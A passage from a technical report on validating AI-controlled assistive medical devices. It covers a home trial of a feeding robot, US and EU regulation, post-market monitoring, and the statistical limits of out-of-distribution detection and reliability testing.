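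Five people aged 42 to 62 each used the robot to eat a meal in an office or conference room. Four had spinal cord injuries and one had a condition that stiffens the joints. Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury and helped design the system, used it to eat a meal in a campus cafeteria. The team later took the robot to Ko's home, where he ate ten meals with it over five days.

The robot stopped if it met more than 1 newton of force while approaching the face. A separate program checked the force sensor and emergency stop button 60 times a second, and the arm stopped if it received no all-clear signal for half a second. The fork could travel 6 centimetres in that half second at 0.12 metres per second, the faster of the two speeds used near the mouth. Any researcher could halt a meal if the participant asked or seemed distressed, or if the robot behaved unexpectedly.

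On campus, the robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports about 80%, but only for entrees. Success varied widely with the food. For one participant, the robot picked up 16 of 17 pieces of sandwich but only 4 of 17 strawberries.

Whether these results are good enough depends on the threshold. Nanavati and colleagues used 80%, which only one of the six meals reached, with 88%, although three others came within two points. The earlier study they drew on had published a threshold of 70%, which four meals exceeded. Nanavati and colleagues say they got 80% by taking the geometric mean of that study's data instead of the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean of success rates cannot be higher than their arithmetic mean, so they may have averaged the failure rates instead.

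Researchers had to step in 24 times during about five hours of meals, or once every 12 minutes on average. They moved plates, realigned the fork and restarted software. Users resolved 47 other problems themselves, but 22 of these came from a single meal in which full-screen pop-ups kept interrupting the app. The share of problems that users resolved ranged from 17% to 89% in the first two participants' meals. The paper's text gives nearly the same two figures but, according to its own table, assigns them to the wrong participants.

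The team changed the system twice during the trial, so the six people used three versions between them. After the first meal, the team made the arm's joints up to 66% faster and fixed a fault that could send the fork straight back to the mouth after the user had moved it away. After the fourth meal, it tightened loose bolts in the gripper and made the software reject planned movements with large, unnecessary swings.

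The three versions picked up food in 79%, 69% and 84% of attempts. The last version may have been better, but it was also tested with different users and food. Repairing faults between meals was sensible in a development study. A trial to support approval would need to keep the version unchanged, or restart the count of results after each repair.

At home, Ko ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others. A laptop and the mouth-operated joystick he uses to control his phone left the robot's arm so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle. Light reflecting off his forehead caused the camera to detect faces where there were none, until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting, face detection was so unreliable that Ko steered the robot to his mouth himself rather than let it approach on its own. Transport had damaged the camera's housing, which shifted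 the fork off the centre of the food.

The limit on large joint movements, a safety repair the team had added on campus, sometimes ruled out every path to the plate at home. Ko got around this by steering the arm to a different starting position. He also found a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth, a use the designers had not anticipated.

Ko fed himself all ten meals, but the robot often needed his manual control. Without it, the robot reached at least 80% success at picking up food in only five meals and at bringing it to his mouth in six. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because the robot needed too much of his attention. An occupational therapist judged that he had improved from fully dependent at meals to needing someone on standby.

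Researchers were present at every meal, so the study did not test unsupervised home use. The campus participants had not used manual steering or most of the personal settings, so the study introduced these features at the same time as the new surroundings. Ko succeeded largely because of these features, but he had helped develop the system, and a new user might not find the same solutions. In a further stage, new users could try the features on campus before the robot is sent to their homes.

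### What US and EU rules ask for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what a marketing submission for an AI-enabled device should contain and how manufacturers should manage the device throughout its life. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. The priority list sets out goals and does not guarantee a publication date.

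The draft deals with unfamiliar conditions mainly through the choice of data. Like the FDA guidance described earlier, it recommends test data that represent the intended users and settings. It also recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups and explain how they will detect a decline after release. It does not set a pass mark for conditions outside the training data. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but a manufacturer who departs from it has to show that they meet the law in another way.

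In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties to those in medical device law if an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law has postponed these duties for high-risk AI to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, including medical devices. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health still qualifies, so the controller of a powered exoskeleton probably would too.

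The Act addresses unfamiliar conditions more directly than the FDA's draft:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- **Data (Article 10):** the data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system.
- **Robustness (Article 15):** the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in its surroundings or from its interaction with people.
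- **Monitoring (Article 72):** the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

These articles leave the numbers to the provider and to technical standards. According to Orrick, the European Commission must now ask standards bodies for standards that cover both the AI Act and the older product laws. The Commission can also limit duties under the Act where a product law has equivalent requirements for AI, so the obligations for medical devices may change before 2028.

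### Recalls and missing clinical trials

A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (American Hospital Association, 2025) summarises its findings. Sixty devices, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. In the study, recalls were associated with a lack of clinical validation. The FDA's most common route to market, 510(k), does not require prospective tests on people.

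The association does not prove that missing trials caused the recalls. A widely sold device has more opportunities to fail and more users to report failures, whether or not its manufacturer ran a trial. Companies also differ in how readily they recall a product. Some of the devices had been on the market only briefly, so any recalls they had were bound to be early, which raises the 43% figure. A device that was never recalled may still work poorly for unfamiliar users, because a recall requires someone to notice the problem.

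Prospective evidence is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some manufacturers may have run trials without registering them, so the true number could be higher. Both studies cover AI devices in general, and their results may not apply to the much smaller group that controls movement or drug delivery.

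### Who monitors devices after release

A home trial is too small to reveal rare injuries. If an exoskeleton seriously injures one user in 1,000 each year, the chance of such an injury during a one-month trial with 30 people is about 0.25%. Among 5,000 users, the manufacturer would expect five such injuries a year.

Suppose the manufacturer expects five injury reports a year and investigates if it receives ten or more. A false alarm would occur in about 3% of years. If the injury rate doubled, the manufacturer would investigate in 54% of years. But if users reported only half of the injuries, a doubled rate would produce about five reports a year, which is the number the manufacturer already expects.

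The FDA asked for comments by 1 December 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). Industry groups replied that existing rules are sufficient, citing controls such as feedback, complaint handling and the correction of faulty products (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's focus on real-world performance timely but wanted the agency to rely on manufacturers' existing quality systems.

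These systems avoid duplicate paperwork and work well for failures that users notice and report. They are weaker at detecting a gradual decline in performance that nobody reports. In its *Washington Download* (2025), AMIA, the US medical informatics association, supported continuous monitoring across different populations and settings. It also asked for measures of safety and clinical outcomes as well as accuracy, and for institutions to share data.

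Hospitals would have to do part of this work. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to the FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations. The association's earlier article on recalls advised healthcare leaders to check more closely whether devices have clinical validation.

The FDA has since begun to fund independent monitoring. ECRI (2026), a US healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a method for tracking performance over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value. He said that ECRI's existing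 network for reporting device problems now also accepted reports about AI, and that these had begun to arrive.

Yesil (2026) adds in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Results are unlikely before 2028 if each hospital must supply a full year of data after joining.

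Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to take it out of use. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: whether to override the device immediately, whether to suspend it across a unit and when it is safe to use again. When an exoskeleton or feeding robot is used at home, no hospital staff are nearby to make these decisions. The user or a caregiver must be able to stop the device, and the manufacturer needs a way to warn every user and withdraw a faulty version. A monitoring network based in hospitals may also miss failures at home unless manufacturers or users report them.

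## What the checks cannot establish

Even if a developer applies every method correctly and the device passes, the detector may miss some unfamiliar conditions, and controllers with equal test scores may behave differently in new conditions. A trial also cannot confirm that dangerous failures are as rare as one in a million hours.

### Why no detector recognises everything unfamiliar

An OOD detector usually learns from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when that is enough. They call detection learnable for a set of possible conditions if some training method approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them as the amount of familiar data grows.

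Suppose a simple detector measures only how far the ankle moves in each stride. In the training data, this range is spread evenly between 20° and 30°. For stroke survivors with stiff ankles, who are missing from the data, it is spread evenly between 12° and 22°. A fifth of each group's strides fall in the overlap, from 20° to 22°. The best decision for those strides depends on how common unfamiliar strides are where the device is used.

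| What the detector does with strides from 20° to 22° | Error rate if 10% of strides are unfamiliar | Error rate if 90% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 2% | 18% |
| Flags them all | 18% | 2% |
| Flags half of them at random | 10% | 10% |

A rule can achieve a 2% error rate in either setting, but no single rule can do so in both. More recordings of healthy walkers would not help, because they do not show how common stiff ankles will be.

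Knowing that share would not solve the problem either, because unfamiliar strides can differ in more than one way. Suppose another group moves the ankle between 28° and 38°. The detector should score a stride of 21° as more suspicious than one of 29° to find stiff ankles, but less suspicious to find this other group. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks readings. In this example, a detector with the best ranking for one group has an AUROC of at most 0.94 for the other, when 0.98 is achievable. The theorem counts any lasting shortfall as a failure, so it does not show that the shortfall is large.

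Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar readings don't overlap. Any finite set of recordings leaves gaps, and a reading that falls in a gap could be unfamiliar or could be a familiar one that the recordings missed. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity, such as neural networks of a fixed size. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to detectors of any complexity.

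The two groups also identify restrictions that make learning possible. Each of these is enough, given a suitable detector:

- Every unfamiliar reading is more than a fixed distance from all familiar ones.
- The two kinds of reading do not overlap, and the frequency of one kind changes smoothly from one value to the next.
- They do not overlap, and the familiar readings are spread continuously over a region with no holes or dents.
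- They do not overlap, and only a finite number of different readings are possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that, with a fixed gap or smooth frequencies, a developer can calculate in advance how much data is enough, provided the familiar readings lie within a region of known size. Under the third restriction, no amount chosen in advance is always enough.

These restrictions are hard to rely on for Tourk and colleagues' ankle exoskeleton. Its sensors can produce only a finite number of windows, but if each of the 2,800 numbers in a window takes 16 bits, there are 2⁴⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible windows. Walking and jogging formed a ring in the autoencoder's codes, with a hole in the middle. A gap is plausible for jumping but not for shallow stairs, which resemble ramps.

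Detectors still work well in many tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often satisfy such restrictions, and the exoskeleton's detector ranked most unfamiliar movements correctly outdoors. A developer can record jumping, kneeling and stair climbing and measure how far each is from the training data, but the result supports a claim about those movements only.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

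Two exoskeleton controllers might both push harder as the wearer walks faster, but one estimates speed from the number of steps per minute and the other from how far the leg swings. Healthy people take both longer and quicker steps as they speed up, so both controllers do equally well on data from healthy people. A stroke survivor may take short, quick steps. The first controller then overestimates the speed and pushes too hard, while the second underestimates it and pushes too weakly.

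D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number used to generate the network's starting weights.

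Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the final stage of training. AUROC varied more between networks on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probability estimates for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the fifth, unfamiliar type.

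A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy differed more between networks on some skin types than it did overall, but only one of the four groups tested showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

In one study, researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the study's main measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions for largely different patients and times, which suggests that they relied on hospital routines to different degrees.

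Later studies found the same problem, though not in every task. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports results for four networks trained with different seeds. Their agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.88 on familiar data and varied little. On images from another source, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.46. Underspecification explains this spread, but most of the average fall of 0.47 was common to all four networks, and even the best did badly.

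In *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of brain-tumour scans from Africa, changing the random seed mattered as much as changing the system for outlining the tumour's core, but the seed mattered far less for outlining the whole tumour. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence researchers need, given this variation, before claiming that one medical imaging model beats another.

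These models interpret images or records and do not control devices. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a finding closer to device control, that controllers trained to imitate an expert can match the demonstrations while relying on the wrong causes. The pole-balancing networks described earlier, most of which did poorly on a longer track, are another example.

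### What targeted stress tests can separate

A developer can often separate such controllers with a test designed around the way they might differ. For the two exoskeleton controllers, a few minutes of short, quick steps would be enough, and would also show that neither is right. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which a developer could apply to an exoskeleton as follows:

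- Compare results between groups, such as people with and without a cane.
- Measure average performance after a specific change, such as a new motion sensor.
- Alter one feature of a recorded stride, such as the sensor's angle, and check whether the output changes as it should.

There is some evidence that artificial changes can predict the effect of real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests models on images altered to imitate a different scanner or patient group. The tests correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison between scanners and in 83% of comparisons between male and female patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces a shift on labelled data, because detecting a shift in unlabelled inputs does not show how it affects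 the model.

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a controller will pass a different one. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly equal scores on the standard test. The models' results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests measured the same weakness. A controller that handles short steps may therefore still fail when a sensor slips.

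A stress-test result also applies only to the set of trained weights that was tested. If a manufacturer retrains the exoskeleton's network with the same design and data, the new version may pass the standard test but fail a stress test that the old one passed. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the stress tests after every retraining.

### How long it takes to show that failures are rare

One dangerous failure per million hours is a reasonable target for a device that thousands of people wear every day. Showing with 95% confidence that a device meets this target takes about 3 million device-hours without a dangerous failure, according to the zero-failure formula. If one occurs, it takes about 4.7 million in total.

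Thirty trial participants who each wore an exoskeleton for four hours a day would need 68 years to reach 3 million hours, while 5,000 users would need 150 days. Direct evidence for such a rate can therefore come only after release, from people already exposed to the risk.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make this argument for software such as aircraft controls. They consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They use "infeasible" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours and class one in a million hours as moderate. But a small device manufacturer could not demonstrate even the moderate rate before release.

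Faster testing helps only some devices. An insulin simulator could run 3 million hours of tests in about three days, but only on its virtual patients. Tests of an exoskeleton can't run faster than its wearer walks.

### Redundancy and earlier evidence

One reply is that a device can be more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose three programs vote on every command, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each fails once in a million commands, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in a trillion commands, or about once in 90 million hours at one command a second.

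The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if they aren't, the failure probability could be as high as about 1% an hour. In an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same treadmill recordings are also likely to fail together, because none was trained on the movements those recordings lack.

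A different kind of backup can help more. Suppose an exoskeleton's controller issues a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and a separate limiter misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000. A dangerous command would then get past both at most once in a million hours. The developer could support the first claim with about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous command, and the second by deliberately triggering about 3,000 dangerous commands on a test rig and having the limiter catch them all.

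Testing a limiter with triggered commands works only if those commands resemble the controller's real failures. A limiter that blocks excessive torque will not stop a push of normal strength at the wrong moment. If the controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the limiter misses one in 20 of them, a dangerous command gets through once every 20,000 hours.

Another reply is to count earlier evidence. Suppose an older version of the exoskeleton has run for 2 million hours without a dangerous failure. If the new version is no more likely to fail, another million such hours are enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian methods that make this kind of "no worse" assumption and give the least favourable result, as the method of Bishop and colleagues does. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments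 Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst-case probabilities for future operation without failure.

Underspecification makes the "no worse" assumption hard to defend for a retrained network, because networks with equal test scores may behave differently outside the test conditions. Conservative methods also have limits. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites research that used them to identify cases in which road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

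### Safety levels for unfamiliar conditions

Safety engineers sort systems into safety integrity levels by how rarely they must fail. In the general standard IEC 61508, the levels for continuously operating systems run from roughly one failure in 100,000 hours (level 1) to one in 100 million (level 4). One failure in a million hours corresponds to level 2.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, proposes similar levels for unfamiliar conditions, in which certifiers would sort conditions from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD", estimate how often each category occurs and set a required performance for each. Lohn argues that detection alone is not enough for a system that has no safe way to stop, and an exoskeleton supporting someone on a stair has none.

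The table applies the idea to a total of one dangerous failure per million hours, divided equally among Lohn's five categories. The shares of use are invented.

| Category | Share of use | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution | 90% | 1 in 4.5 million hours | 13.5 million |
| Near-Distribution | 9% | 1 in 450,000 hours | 1.35 million |
| Somewhat OOD | 0.9% | 1 in 45,000 hours | 135,000 |
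| Far OOD | 0.09% | 1 in 4,500 hours | 13,500 |
| Very Far OOD | 0.01% | 1 in 500 hours | 1,500 |

The proposal's practical advantage is that it directs testing to conditions that ordinary use rarely produces. A developer could deliberately collect 1,500 hours of very unfamiliar use, which would take 15 million hours to occur naturally. But the proposal still requires millions of hours in familiar conditions, and the result depends on the estimated share of use in each category. If very unfamiliar conditions were ten times as common as expected, failures in that category alone could reach twice the total allowed.

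Sorting conditions by distance from the training data is also difficult. Lohn tested five image classifiers on 1,000 images that he had blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded. Accuracy often fell gradually, which supports sorting conditions into levels. Yet many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering about the same area, and classifiers that performed well under one kind of change could perform badly under another. Two conditions can therefore be equally far from the training data by one measure, yet one can be much more dangerous than the other.

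Lohn's evidence covers image and speech recognition, where one error does not alter the next input. An exoskeleton controller runs in a closed loop and can become unstable, so its performance may collapse suddenly. The categories are therefore more useful for planning tests than for certifying a failure rate. A developer should define them by physical changes, such as slope or sensor position, and measure the controller's errors in each category.

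Standards have not yet filled the gap. The certification company Nemko notes that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, does not assign numerical safety integrity levels to AI. ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, a newer document with examples of how to apply functional safety to AI, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to a project listing.

### The link between tested and untested conditions

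For any finite set of tests, two controllers could behave identically in every test and differently everywhere else. A developer cannot tell from test results alone which one they have. Every guarantee about untested conditions therefore needs an assumption that links them to the tested ones. A proof relies on a model of the body, and a simulated failure rate relies on a distribution of virtual users. Evidence from an earlier version may rely on the claim that the new version is no worse.

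Stating the assumption that links tested conditions to untested ones shows how far a result extends. Suppose a developer tests an exoskeleton on slopes of 5° and 10° and finds a timing error of 2% of a stride on both, against a limit of 5%. The developer assumes that each extra degree of slope changes the error by at most half a percentage point. If that assumption holds, the error stays within the limit on every slope from level ground up to 16°. The tests don't establish whether it does so on steeper slopes.

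The assumption can still be wrong. If the controller switches from a level-ground network to a ramp network at 8°, the error could jump there, and tests at 5° and 10° would not reveal it. Because the developer has stated the assumption, a reviewer who knows about the switch can ask for tests just below and above 8°.
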